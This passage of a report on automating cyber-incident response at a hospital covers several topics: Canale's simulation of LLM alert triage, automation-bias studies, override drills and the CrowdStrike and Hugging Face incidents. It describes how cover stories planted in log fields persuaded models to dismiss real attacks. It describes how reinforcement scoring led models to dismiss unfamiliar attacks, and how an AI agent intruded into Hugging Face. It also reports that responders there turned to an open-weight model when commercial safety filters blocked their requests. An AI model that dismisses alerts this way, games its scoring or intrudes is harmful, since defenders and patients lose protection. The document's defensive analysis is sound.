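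Under those scores, dismissal scores an average of 1 − 2*p* and review an average of 0.5*p*, so dismissal scores higher whenever *p* is below 0.4. With the hospital's illustrative costs, dismissal was the better choice only when *p* was below 0.0002. All six reinforcement runs increased the share of attacks that the model dismissed. After one pass through the labelled examples, the model dismissed 36% of attacks of types missing from its training. After reinforcement, it dismissed between 43% and 86% of them. A second pass through the examples, without reinforcement, reduced the share to 13%.

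Canale then made the penalty for dismissing an attack five times as large, which lowers the break-even point to about 0.15. In one run the share of unfamiliar attacks dismissed fell from 57% to 43%, and in another it rose from 68% to 70%. The results were mixed partly because the training method compares each answer with others to the same alert and rescales the differences, which often cancels out a larger penalty. He presents the faulty incentive as a hypothesis, which he couldn't test directly because the trained models gave their confidence as 0.9 in every answer. The hospital should still compare the break-even point implied by its training scores with the one implied by its own costs before it trains anything.

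### Optimal stopping

The basic rule treats *p* as fixed, but each new observation changes it, and each further minute of watching allows more damage if the attack is real. Optimal stopping is the mathematics of deciding when to stop watching and act.

Suppose that *p* for the records server is 0.75. Isolating it at once has an expected cost of 100,000, and calling the operator costs 75,000. The system could instead spend one minute testing whether the renamed files still open. Assume that they fail to open in 90% of ransomware attacks and 10% of migrations. If they fail, *p* rises to 0.96 and the system isolates the server. If they open, *p* falls to 0.25 and the system calls the operator. The expected cost of this plan is 21,250:

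- 3,750 for the minute's delay
- 10,000 for migrations that the test mistakes for ransomware
- 7,500 for ransomware that the test misses and the operator catches later

A quick automated check can do much less harm than acting at once or waiting for a person, but it is less useful if an attacker can influence it.

In his thesis, Hammar formulates intrusion prevention as a problem with several stops, each triggering a defensive action. He proves structural properties of the best strategies and uses threshold strategies that his algorithms can learn. In a later chapter, the attacker also chooses when to act. Hammar's strategies are optimal in that they minimize loss under the fitted model and the chosen loss values. The hospital could add asking a human reviewer to such a model as one more action, with its own loss value and delay.

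### Waiting and acting in Canale's simulation

Canale also compared waiting with acting. He simulated a company with 200 people, 343 managed devices and 23 services running on 166 machines, basing it on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. The company's 35 log sources produced about 415,000 events a day. He inserted 26 types of attack, along with legitimate activity that resembles them, such as nightly backups and engineers using emergency access. Since he generated the attacks, he knew which alerts were real.

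Detectors first score the events, and a second stage combines weak signals about the same person or machine into one alert. A language model then reads the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and some background, such as whether an engineer is on call. For the response test, Canale used a two-day run with 73 attacks, and the first two stages detected 39 of them.

When a person reviewed every alert, the simulated team contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes and did 76 reviews a day. Under automatic containment, the system isolated a person's account or a machine as soon as the model classified an alert as malicious with at least 0.8 confidence. It closed alerts classified as benign and sent the rest to a person. Automatic containment stopped only 17 attacks, but in a median of 8.9 minutes and with 6 reviews a day. The system took 16 actions a day, 2 of them against legitimate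 activity, such as an engineer responding to an incident. Raising the required confidence to 0.95 reduced the total to 14 actions a day, 1.3 of them against legitimate activity.

Containing 15 fewer attacks matters more than saving 20 minutes, because a person may never see an attack whose alert the model closes. But containing machines and closing alerts are separate powers, so a hospital could let the system isolate laptops while people review everything the model calls benign. None of Canale's three policies tests that combination.

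The daily rates are also based on small numbers. The scored period lasted a day and a half, so 2 wrongful actions a day means 3 out of 24, and 1.3 a day means 2 out of 21. Those results are too close to show that the stricter setting was safer.

If the other 21 of the 24 actions were correct, the system was right 88% of the time, above both of the hospital's thresholds. But 65 of the run's 114 alerts concerned real attacks, a far higher proportion than a hospital would see. If each action answered one alert, the system acted on about a third of the real alerts and 6% of the false ones. At the same rates, a hospital with 49 false alerts for every real one would have about nine wrongful containments for each correct one. *p* would then be about 0.10, which is barely enough to justify isolating a laptop and far too low for the records server.

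### Attacks the model dismissed

Canale tested two of Google's models on the same 114 alerts. Both removed about 90% of the false alarms, reducing them from 32.7 a day to 2.7 with the cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, and to 3.3 with Gemini 4. But flash-lite left 17 of the 39 detected attacks (44%) without an open alert, and Gemini 4 left 12 (31%). A manager who saw only the number of closed alerts would not notice that these attacks had no open alert.

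An attacker can increase it by writing misleading text in logged fields, such as a program's name or the reason given for emergency access. Direct instructions to the model rarely worked. When every field the attacker could write to contained such text, flash-lite dismissed one attack because of it and Gemini 4 dismissed none.

Plausible cover stories, such as a claim that the activity was authorised maintenance, worked better. Canale had another model write these stories and try again after seeing only the verdict. Flash-lite dismissed 19 of 46 attacks without any persuasion. The attacker persuaded it to dismiss 22% of the remaining 27 on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 dismissed 4 of 28 without persuasion, and the attacker succeeded with 17% of the other 24 on the first attempt and with no more in the next three. Most attempts backfired and made the model call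 the activity malicious, so an attacker with only one try takes a considerable risk. Repeated feedback helped the attacker, as it did in the port-scan experiment by North and colleagues.

### The fixed policy

Canale's remedy was a fixed policy outside the model. The first version let the model close an alert only if the model's stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the detection system's risk score was below 0.9. This caught 6 of the 17 attacks that flash-lite had missed, but added 4.6 false alarms a day. It also reduced the success rate of cover stories against flash-lite within eight attempts from 56% to 30%.

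The complete version had better detection, which treated people, devices and services as more suspicious if they were linked to others under suspicion. It sent the most severe signals, and every alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more, straight to analysts. The model, Gemini 4, received only the rest. Over three simulated two-day periods, the system detected 127 of 209 attacks. Analysts would have received 102 of those 127 whatever the model's output. The model filtered out none of the other 25, and it reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

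Four rounds of cover stories did not hide any of seven attacks from the analysts. Gemini 4 closed two of the targeted alerts, but each of those attacks had raised another alert that the attacker could not influence. But the model lost four attacks in three new simulated periods, so losing none earlier was partly luck. Much of the success also came from better detection. In one period, Gemini 4 preserved 37% of all attacks with the simpler detection stage and 67% with the better one, with the same number of false alarms.

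The policy cannot help with attacks that never raise an alert. The complete system detected 88% of attacks of the types used to tune its rules, but only 17% of attacks of the types held back from tuning.

Canale's policy limits what the model may dismiss, and *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) applies the same idea to what a model may do. A policy engine defines the possible actions, so planted text that deceives the model cannot trigger any others. The paper cites precedents from industrial control systems, which run machinery such as pumps and turbines. NIST's guidance for those systems restricts automated containment to actions that operators have vetted. Such a limit reduces the harm from a wrong *p* but does not correct *p*, so a saboteur can still try to provoke the isolation of the records server if that action is permitted.

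### What one author's simulation can support

Canale is the study's only author, and he also wrote the design essay whose architecture he tests, built the simulated company, chose its attacks and scored the results. He has published the code and result files, so others can check his work, but anyone who reran the simulation would be relying on the same assumptions.

Some of those assumptions favour the system. Every layer of the company keeps logs, and normally every log contains the identifiers needed to link it to the others. The two-day runs contain about 49 attacks a day against 200 people. The human reviewers have a realistic delay, but Canale describes no error rate for them, so the comparison may favour them too. The response test uses only one run, and the test of cover stories against the complete system uses only seven attacks.

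He also tried the detection methods on real login data from Los Alamos National Laboratory. They detected the activity of a team hired to imitate attackers only once while keeping false alarms to an acceptable number. The simulation is good evidence that a model can remove real attacks along with false alarms, because this happened even under favourable conditions. The figures of 8.9 and 28.7 minutes are much weaker evidence of what a hospital would experience.

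### The NCSC's ranking by risk

Under the NCSC's framework, defenders automate the least risky actions first, so the decision to automate depends on the action rather than the alert. *One does not simply defend agentically*, the NCSC post that sets out the framework, argues that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. According to ITPro, Chismon attributes this more to organisational politics than to technical obstacles. An attacker who breaks something loses little, while a defender must first convince colleagues that an automated action will not harm the business.

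This ranking depends mainly on the formula's *C*. Two actions with the same *C* rank equally, even if one stops ransomware that destroys more of a ward's files every minute and the other stops a slow password-guesser. Under the formula, the ransomware response would be automated sooner because its *D* is larger. Automating the lowest-risk actions first could also give a hospital plenty of automated advice without speeding up containment.

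The NCSC's approach has a large advantage because the hospital can estimate *C* from rehearsals and outage records on its own network, whereas *p* depends on an opponent who is trying to distort it. If *C* is close to zero, the threshold is too, and a bad estimate of *p* does little harm. That is why Chismon's research question about proving that "low risk" actions really are low risk is so important. One of his examples is whether AI can take a program apart and list every network connection it could make. With that list for the records software, the hospital could block all other connections from the server without fear of interrupting clinicians.

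A reasonable procedure would use both methods. The hospital could rank its actions by *C*, automate those whose thresholds are near zero, and use the formula for the rest, where a delay may do enough harm to justify some wrongful containments.

### The case for machine speed

The argument for acting at once is strongest when an intruder can finish before a person responds. The most relevant measurement is breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and their move to a second machine. If breakout takes an hour, human review will usually be quick enough, since the median review in Canale's simulation took 28.7 minutes. If it takes 15 minutes, automatic containment at 8.9 minutes may stop an intruder whom a reviewer would be too late to stop. If it takes two minutes, neither is fast enough, and the hospital has to rely on preventing the access or limiting what a single machine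 can reach.

Official statements about speed are less precise. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* quotes the NCSC's warning that "activities that once took weeks can now take minutes". This general claim comes without a sample of intrusions or a median time. In December 2026, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* added that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculus for every organisation. Both statements suggest that *D* is rising, but a hospital can't derive a threshold from them.

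According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the security firm Infrawatch tracked 10,848 services on 8,105 hosts running frameworks in which AI agents look for weaknesses and attack them. Developers built these tools for authorised security testing, but criminals have adopted them. The count doesn't show how many of the hosts belong to criminals or how quickly any attack succeeds.

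Fast detection is also of limited use if most alerts are false. Canale tested one of his detection methods on real records from an attack exercise organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It detected all three labelled attacks 140 seconds after their first recorded event, but raised 109 false alarms a day. Over the roughly eight days scored, that is almost 300 false alarms for each attack (a *p* of about 0.003), so an automated response to every alert would nearly always have been wrong.

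### How far to trust *p*

Detection systems often produce a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability but isn't one. A system is well calibrated if about 80% of the alerts it scores at 0.8 are real. Suppose it scores an alert for the records server at 0.9, but only 60% of alerts with that score are real. Isolating the server then has an expected cost of 160,000, compared with 60,000 for waiting.

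The Brier score measures this kind of error as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. In Canale's tests, flash-lite's stated confidence scored 0.25 and Gemini 4's scored 0.18. The risk scores from his best detection stage did better, at 0.10. He recommends calculating confidence separately from the text the model writes, for instance by calibrating the probability of its verdict on alerts it has not seen, but he did not test this.

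Calibration can also fail when conditions on the network change. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) found that, on a practice network, the average chance of a false alert per type of attack step in each time interval was 1.7% without ordinary users and 3.3% with them. Suppose one interval in a hundred contains a real attack step and the detector catches 90% of them. An alert then has a 35% chance of being real on the network without users and a 22% chance on the one with them. A hospital that calibrated its system during a quiet trial would therefore isolate too many machines once the wards were busy.

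Ordinary recalibration can correct for busy wards, but an attacker adapts. The attacker can use a cover story to lower the system's estimate of *p* during a real attack, or faked ransomware to raise it when there is none. Immediate action is therefore safest when legitimate users almost never set off the trigger and the action does little harm if the trigger is wrong. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC's advice on automated attack tools includes using honeytokens, which are decoys like the hospital's decoy folder, and limiting how many requests an account can make. A touched decoy justifies a high *p*, and slowing down one account has a low *C*.

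A saboteur who discovers a decoy can touch it deliberately. They gain almost nothing if the response is to slow down one account, but if the response is to isolate the records server, a single click can take the patients' charts offline. The hospital should therefore limit automatic action to what it could tolerate if *p* were completely wrong.

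## Whether operators can judge an automated response in time

Late on Saturday, the hospital's operator receives a message that the system has detected ransomware and isolated the records server. The emergency department has already phoned to say that its charts are gone. The operator can reconnect the server with one command, but that would be a serious mistake if the ransomware is real. Based on the earlier cost estimates, the operator has 20 minutes to recognise a false alarm. Whether that is enough depends on what the operator can find out and how much the message has already swayed them.

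### What the operator needs to know

| What the operator needs to know | What others might keep secret | What the operator can do without the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Which activity led to the isolation | The supplier's detection rules; an intelligence agency's sources | Check whether the renamed files still open and which account renamed them |
| How uncertain the system is | The supplier's raw scores and test results | Look up how many similar alarms at the hospital were real |
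| What depends on the server | Nothing, since this is the hospital's own information | Phone the wards if the hospital's list is out of date |
| Whether anyone scheduled a migration | Nothing, for the same reason | Phone the engineer on a number from the staff directory, because an attacker could have forged the ticket |
| What a rollback would do | The supplier's full playbook | Reconnect only the emergency department's workstations first |

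An operator can use the hospital's own facts to judge whether an alarm is real, without knowing the supplier's secrets, such as the detection threshold. Suppose half of such alarms are real, and the operator learns that an approved migration began at the same minute, under the account that made the changes. If nearly every false alarm but only one in fifty real attacks fit this pattern, the chance of ransomware falls from 50% to about 2%.

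Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, observed local knowledge playing this role in a university's SOC. They spent 14 months there, built an AI assistant that investigates alerts, and compared its draft reports with what six analysts filed on 108 tickets. The assistant labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 came from a single rule about a type of network tunnel. The analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels on their own devices, but none of the assistant's tools contained that fact.

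Banstola and colleagues did not publish the assistant's code or instructions, because they would show outsiders what the SOC can and cannot detect. The analysts could still see every query the assistant ran and its raw result. A supplier can likewise protect its design from outsiders and still show the operator the evidence.

Secrecy does more harm when the secret information is the only evidence for the response. Suppose an intelligence agency has warned the supplier that criminals have a hidden foothold in this type of server, and the system isolates the server for that reason. The warning could be true even if the files open normally and the migration is genuine. The operator could restore limited access to the charts, but someone cleared to read the warning would have to decide whether to reconnect the server fully, and that person would have to be reachable on a Saturday night.

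### Accepting a wrong verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement against the evidence. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured it among 167 professional security analysts while testing a Microsoft product for Microsoft. Each analyst judged 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI. Another saw an AI agent's verdicts and brief reasons, and was told how often the agent was right. A third received the emails sorted by the agent, with suspected attacks first, but did not know an agent was involved.

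The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono invented some. Each analyst's 25 emails included one malicious email that the agent had supposedly judged harmless and one harmless email that it had supposedly judged malicious.

| Type of email | Analysts who saw the verdict | Analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and the agent was right | 88% judged it correctly | 82% |
| Harmless, and the agent was right | 86% judged it correctly | 65% |
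| Malicious, but the agent called it harmless | 46% missed the attack | 17% |
| Harmless, but the agent called it malicious | 54% wrongly called it malicious | 48% |

False reassurance did the most harm, increasing missed attacks by 29 percentage points. Some of that increase may come from the order of the emails, since analysts who saw the verdicts reached this attack at the end, among the emails that appeared harmless. A comparison with the third group, which had the same order, could have separated the two effects, but Bono doesn't report how many attacks that group missed.

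Agreeing with the agent also helped analysts clear harmless emails. In a queue with 19 harmless emails and one attack the agent had missed, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts cleared about four more harmless emails on average, but they also missed 0.29 more attacks. Showing the verdicts is worthwhile only if a missed attack does less than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may be true of minor phishing but is unlikely for ransomware.

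The last row is closest to the operator's problem, because an operator who suspects a wrongful containment is checking a verdict of "malicious". Bono found no significant bias there and concluded that analysts don't rubber-stamp such verdicts. But with about 50 people in each group and one such email each, the study could easily have missed an increase of 20 points. More worryingly, analysts without AI were also wrong about half the time.

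Bono recommends letting the agent close the emails it judges harmless, partly because analysts tend to agree with it. But analysts who saw the agent's verdict still caught 54% of the attacks it had wrongly judged harmless, while closing the emails automatically would have missed all of the misjudged attacks.

Experience may weaken automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. Studies of experts doing their usual work found much weaker evidence or none. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US military academy at West Point with the general public on easy identification tasks where the AI gave wrong advice. After adjustment for age, sex, trust in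 AI and several other differences, the West Point participants' odds of following the advice were about 0.39 times the public's. Bono's results are a reason not to rely on expertise alone, since his participants were professionals doing a routine part of their job.

Time pressure may make errors that result from AI advice worse without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, their estimate moved from one side of 25% to the other after they saw the advice. These changes corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times. The rate of harmful changes stayed at about 7% under time pressure, but the estimates appeared to be further from the truth.

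The effort an override takes also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. If the hospital's operator can accept an isolation with one click but must complete a form to reverse it, the operator will probably leave some wrongful isolations in place.

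### Lost awareness, overload and lost skill

Even an operator who doesn't trust the system too much can misjudge a response, because people who only watch a process often lose track of it. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a car-navigation task with five levels of help from an expert system, from none to full automation. When the system failed, people who had left the decisions to it took longer to decide and understood the situation less well. Similarly, an operator who hasn't been approving a response system's actions may not know what it has already done, such as starting a migration an hour earlier.

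False alarms leave operators less time for each decision. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance* (2023), Layman and Roden asked two groups to separate true from false intrusion alarms. For one group 50% of the alarms were false, and for the other 86% were. The median participant in the 86% group took 40% longer and had 47% lower precision (the share of alarms they called real that were real). The groups did not differ significantly in the share of true alarms they recognised.

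The fall in precision doesn't by itself show worse judgement, because precision drops as the share of false alarms rises. An analyst who consistently recognises 80% of true alarms and wrongly accepts 30% of false ones would have a precision of 73% when half the alarms are false and 30% when 86% are. The extra time is better evidence of a burden. Conditions in a real SOC can be harsher, since some of the false-alert shares cited earlier were as high as 99%.

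The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. If AI was the cause, skill may fade quickly, because the doctors had used it for only a few months.

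Some security analysts also fear that relying on AI will erode their skills. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations. One compared analysts' dependence on language models to people losing the ability to read a paper map, and predicted that there would be SOCs that could no longer function without AI. The interviews did not measure whether analysts' skills had declined.

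### What analysts do and what they say

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire sent to GPT-4 over the ten months to March 2024. In about 31% of the queries, analysts asked about commands, such as what a line of code found on a machine would do, and in 22% they asked for help with writing. They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%. CSIRO, the Australian science agency that led the work, concludes in its *AI cybersecurity study* that analysts preferred evidence and context to answers.

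The setting is another possible explanation. GPT-4 had no access to the firm's internal systems, and analysts could not give it confidential data, so it often lacked the facts needed for a verdict. Singh and colleagues also did not measure speed or accuracy, so their figures show what analysts asked for but not whether the replies improved any decision. CSIRO plans a follow-up with two years of data and interviews.

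*A2C* (2024), by Tariq and colleagues at CSIRO, goes a step beyond learning to defer and proposes that the person and the AI system investigate a case together if both are unsure about it. Joint investigation could help the hospital's operator, but it takes the most time while the emergency department is waiting.

Banstola and colleagues had better evidence of how analysts behaved because they could compare each draft with the filed ticket. Analysts used at least part of the assistant's text on 91% of tickets but kept its verdict on only 67% and its recommended action on 69%. They deleted the recommended action on 34 tickets and never added a stronger one. This suggests the analysts were making their own decisions, but the study had no independent check on whether those decisions were right. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the assistant.

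On 26 tickets, they removed the assistant's statement of uncertainty before filing. If the night operator at the hospital did this, the morning shift would receive a report that didn't mention the uncertainty and might not recheck the incident.

Analysts' estimates of the time they save can differ from recorded times. One of the university's analysts said the assistant saved ten minutes a ticket, and estimated that without it a routine ticket took 8 minutes and a complex one 20 to 30. That analyst's recorded median with the assistant was 20.6 minutes. The recorded time included interruptions, so it neither confirms nor disproves the saving. The two busiest users had medians of 9.9 and 7.6 minutes, which fit their claims better.

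In a Microsoft trial, 149 novices worked 25.9% faster and 7% more accurately with the company's Security Copilot, according to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). The survey notes that Microsoft was evaluating its own product, that the trial was unblinded and that nobody has independently replicated it.

Participants in Thurner and colleagues' interviews expressed little trust in AI. In almost every interview they rated over-reliance as the highest of five risks, yet a few admitted that they did not always check a model's output. One manager described how people skip a review because it is easier, "and then they skip it again and again". A survey of that manager's team might show low trust even while the approval log showed that people were skipping reviews.

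Most participants also wanted language models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. That preference makes sense for a model that only raises alerts, but if the model can isolate the records server, each false alarm wrongly isolates the server.

### Whether explanations help

An explanation can help an operator find a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested four kinds of explanation on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students, who each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind.

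| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time | Trust score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 54.2 |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 62.7 |
| What would have changed the verdict | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 71.4 |
| Confidence level, with more detail on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 77.9 |

Written reasons were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. People did better when they could explore what would have changed the verdict, although they found this the most tiring. The difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant.

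The trust score comes from a questionnaire about how much people trust automation. Rajhans, who works at the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls it a measure of calibration, but it can't show whether people trusted the right recommendations. The study also had no group without explanations and did not report accuracy separately for correct and incorrect AI advice. Accuracy could therefore have risen because people agreed more often with advice that was usually right.

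*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises experiments outside security in which explanations increased over-reliance on AI, and others in which they reduced it because checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. The university's experience fits this. Banstola and colleagues' assistant at first reported its findings only as text, and analysts hardly used it. After it began attaching screenshots from the original security tools, which analysts could check without repeating the search, its share of tickets rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four. Other improvements made in the same period may have contributed, and wider use does not show that analysts made better decisions.

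The sentence "file activity is consistent with ransomware" would not help the hospital's operator much. A list of 12 renamed files, with a button to try opening each one on an isolated copy, would let the operator test the claim in a minute. A line stating that the system found no scheduled migration, and naming the calendar it searched, would also let the operator test it. If the engineer had entered the migration in a different calendar, the operator could then see the mistake.

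*Trusting the Tool* also notes that people rely less on AI if they must decide before seeing its recommendation. Under prior approval, the hospital could apply this by showing operators the evidence before the proposed isolation. The method largely fails under supervised automation because the server is already isolated, so operators know what the AI decided. If another person on duty hasn't seen the alert, they could give an independent opinion.

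It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a live override. Rajhans's participants spent about 20 seconds on each simulated alert, and no patient was waiting on the decision. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies have examined how such signals affect analysts' decisions. The finding about easy checking is the safest to apply, because it depends more on how much effort checking takes than on the subject matter.

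### Oversight in name only

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He also argued that such policies do harm, because having a human overseer makes a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to adopt and gives agencies and suppliers someone to blame for its errors.

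In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price criticize lawmakers for often requiring a human without deciding what that human is for. A person might be there to correct errors, slow a process down, preserve someone's dignity or take responsibility. These jobs need different powers and training. A person whose only job is to take responsibility may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a system they barely control.

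The night shift at the hospital could fit that description. The contract allows the operator to reverse any isolation, but at 02:00 the operator is alone with 40 unread alerts and can't see why the system acted. If a patient then has an allergic reaction that the missing chart would have prevented, investigators will find a named person who could have reconnected the server and did not. Participants in the study by Thurner and colleagues already worry about this. One chief information security officer asked whether the analyst, the manager, the security chief or the supplier would be responsible for a model's mistake.

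The objection is a strong argument against using the operator's presence to justify giving the system more authority, but a weaker argument for removing the operator. In Bono's experiment, biased analysts still caught more than half of the attacks that the agent had labeled harmless. Green himself would require agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and then to submit the case to public review. The hospital would have to get that evidence by testing its own operators.

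### Testing the operator and the override

The hospital could run override drills in which the system isolates a copy of the records server and the operator decides whether to reconnect it. Half the drills should involve a harmless migration and half a simulated attack. If every drill involved a harmless migration, an operator who always reconnected the server would get a perfect score. Operators who correctly reverse 18 of 20 wrongful isolations but also reverse 9 of 20 justified ones are dangerous, however quick they are, because they reconnect the server in nearly half of the attacks. The intervention probability in SecODD would not reveal this problem, because it measures whether someone overrides in time, not whether they should have.

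Operators usually know when they are in a drill, so planted test alerts may give a more realistic result. *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) presents software that inserts synthetic attacks into a SOC's network traffic at times the analysts don't know, then compares their reports with what it inserted. In an experiment, 124 students looked for two attacks using one of two configurations of a real SOC. One configuration produced more irrelevant alerts. The method detected the difference in performance between the configurations and found no differences where there should have been none. The experiment tested how well students identified and investigated attacks, so it supports using planted alerts to measure judgement, but it does not show how well professionals override an automated containment.

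Planted tests have limits. If an operator handles 27 of 30 correctly, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 73% and 98%. Frequent tests also make wrongful isolations seem more common than they are, which may keep operators unusually alert. The tests take time away from real incidents, and a supervisor must be able to identify them immediately if an attack begins.

The hospital needs a second limit on automated isolations, based on how many its operators can review. Suppose a careful judgement takes ten minutes on average, which is within the range of the university analysts' medians. One operator can then review at most six isolations an hour. If isolations arrive at random and review times vary widely, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait before review begins of 10 minutes at three an hour and 50 minutes at five an hour. The action envelope in the earlier example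 allowed five laptop isolations every ten minutes, or 30 an hour, which contains the damage but would overwhelm the operator who is supposed to catch the mistakes.

Measured override times are the most direct evidence of the kind Green demands, provided that timing starts when the service stops. Suppose the system isolates the server at 23:00. The operator opens the alert at 23:09 and decides at 23:21, and the charts return at 23:40. A study that timed only the decision would record 12 minutes, although the emergency department had no charts for 40. Bono timed emails, and Banstola and colleagues timed tickets from the moment an analyst loaded them. Neither study timed an operator reversing an automated containment.

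The hospital should therefore record all four times in every drill and real incident, with separate results for nights and weekends. If Saturday's operators keep failing even with better training and a lighter workload, the hospital should set the system's authority on Saturdays as if nobody were on duty.

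## Who holds the override: the owner, the supplier or the state

An operator can recognise a false alarm in time but be unable to correct it because someone outside the hospital controls the part that needs changing. The supplier of the defensive product may send new detection rules to every machine overnight, and the supplier of a hosted AI model can block a request or replace the model. A contractor may run the hospital's SOC and hold the only administrator login. A government agency may get an internet provider to block an address that the hospital needs. The hospital, as system owner, suffers the effects of each interruption but may not have the final say.

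### A contractor with different costs

Suppose the hospital pays a contractor to run its SOC at night. If the contractor's system isolates the records server, the hospital's duty manager, who knows about the migration, has to phone the contractor and persuade a stranger to reconnect it. The hospital could keep an administrator account for such cases, but the contractor's playbook may isolate the server again a minute after the manager reconnects it. The manager's override therefore also has to suppress that playbook for a set time.

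The contract can make the disagreement worse. Using the earlier estimates of 400,000 for a wrongful isolation and 100,000 for waiting during a real attack, the hospital breaks even when the probability of an attack is 80%. Suppose the contractor must pay for all the attack damage but only a tenth of any outage it causes. Its break-even point is 40,000/140,000, or 29%. If both agree that the probability is 50%, isolating the server saves the contractor money but loses the hospital money. The hospital should either make the contractor pay the same share of both costs or set the threshold itself.

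### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running Falcon, its monitoring program. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, banks and health services. NHS England reported that most GP practices were disrupted because a widely used system for appointments and patient records had failed. An ordinary software error caused the outage, not AI, and it spread so far because the supplier could change its customers' machines without asking them.

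The file contained instructions for detecting a new way of misusing named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's technical analysis, published that August, the detection rules were designed to use 21 values, but the installed program supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program had never had to read it. The new file required a specific value there, so the program tried to read one that did not exist. Because Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole machine. CrowdStrike's automatic check before release missed the problem because it was also designed for 21 values.

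Customers could already choose to stay one or two releases behind the latest version of Falcon. That setting covered the program and the machine-learning models that came with it, but not the smaller files of detection content, which CrowdStrike sent out separately so that machines could recognise new attacks quickly. A hospital that stayed two releases behind would still have received the faulty file.

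CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines that had already crashed could not run long enough to download the correction. Staff had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand, often after finding a separate key to unlock an encrypted disk. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July.

CrowdStrike has since begun releasing detection content in stages, and customers can choose when and where to install it. The hospital could now send new content to 20 office computers first and keep it off the records server for two hours. In July 2024, that delay would have protected the server, because CrowdStrike withdrew the file in less than two hours. A one-hour delay would have worked only if someone had noticed the office computers crashing and stopped the rest of the rollout. During a two-hour delay, however, the server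 can't detect whatever the new content was meant to catch.

Customers have less control over an AI model that runs on the supplier's servers, because they have no installed copy to keep. If the supplier replaces the model, a hospital's thresholds may not suit the new model's scores. The hospital should ask for the right to keep using, for a fixed period, a version it has tested, and for notice before the supplier withdraws that version.

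### Hugging Face and the blocked investigation

In July 2026, an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software. It then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. The company uses a language model to triage its telemetry, and a combination of signals from this triage alerted it to the intrusion.

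The responders then had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyse. They first tried frontier models from commercial providers, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands and malicious code. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and used it on the company's own machines. It helped them reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials that the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It does not report how much time the responders lost to the blocked requests.

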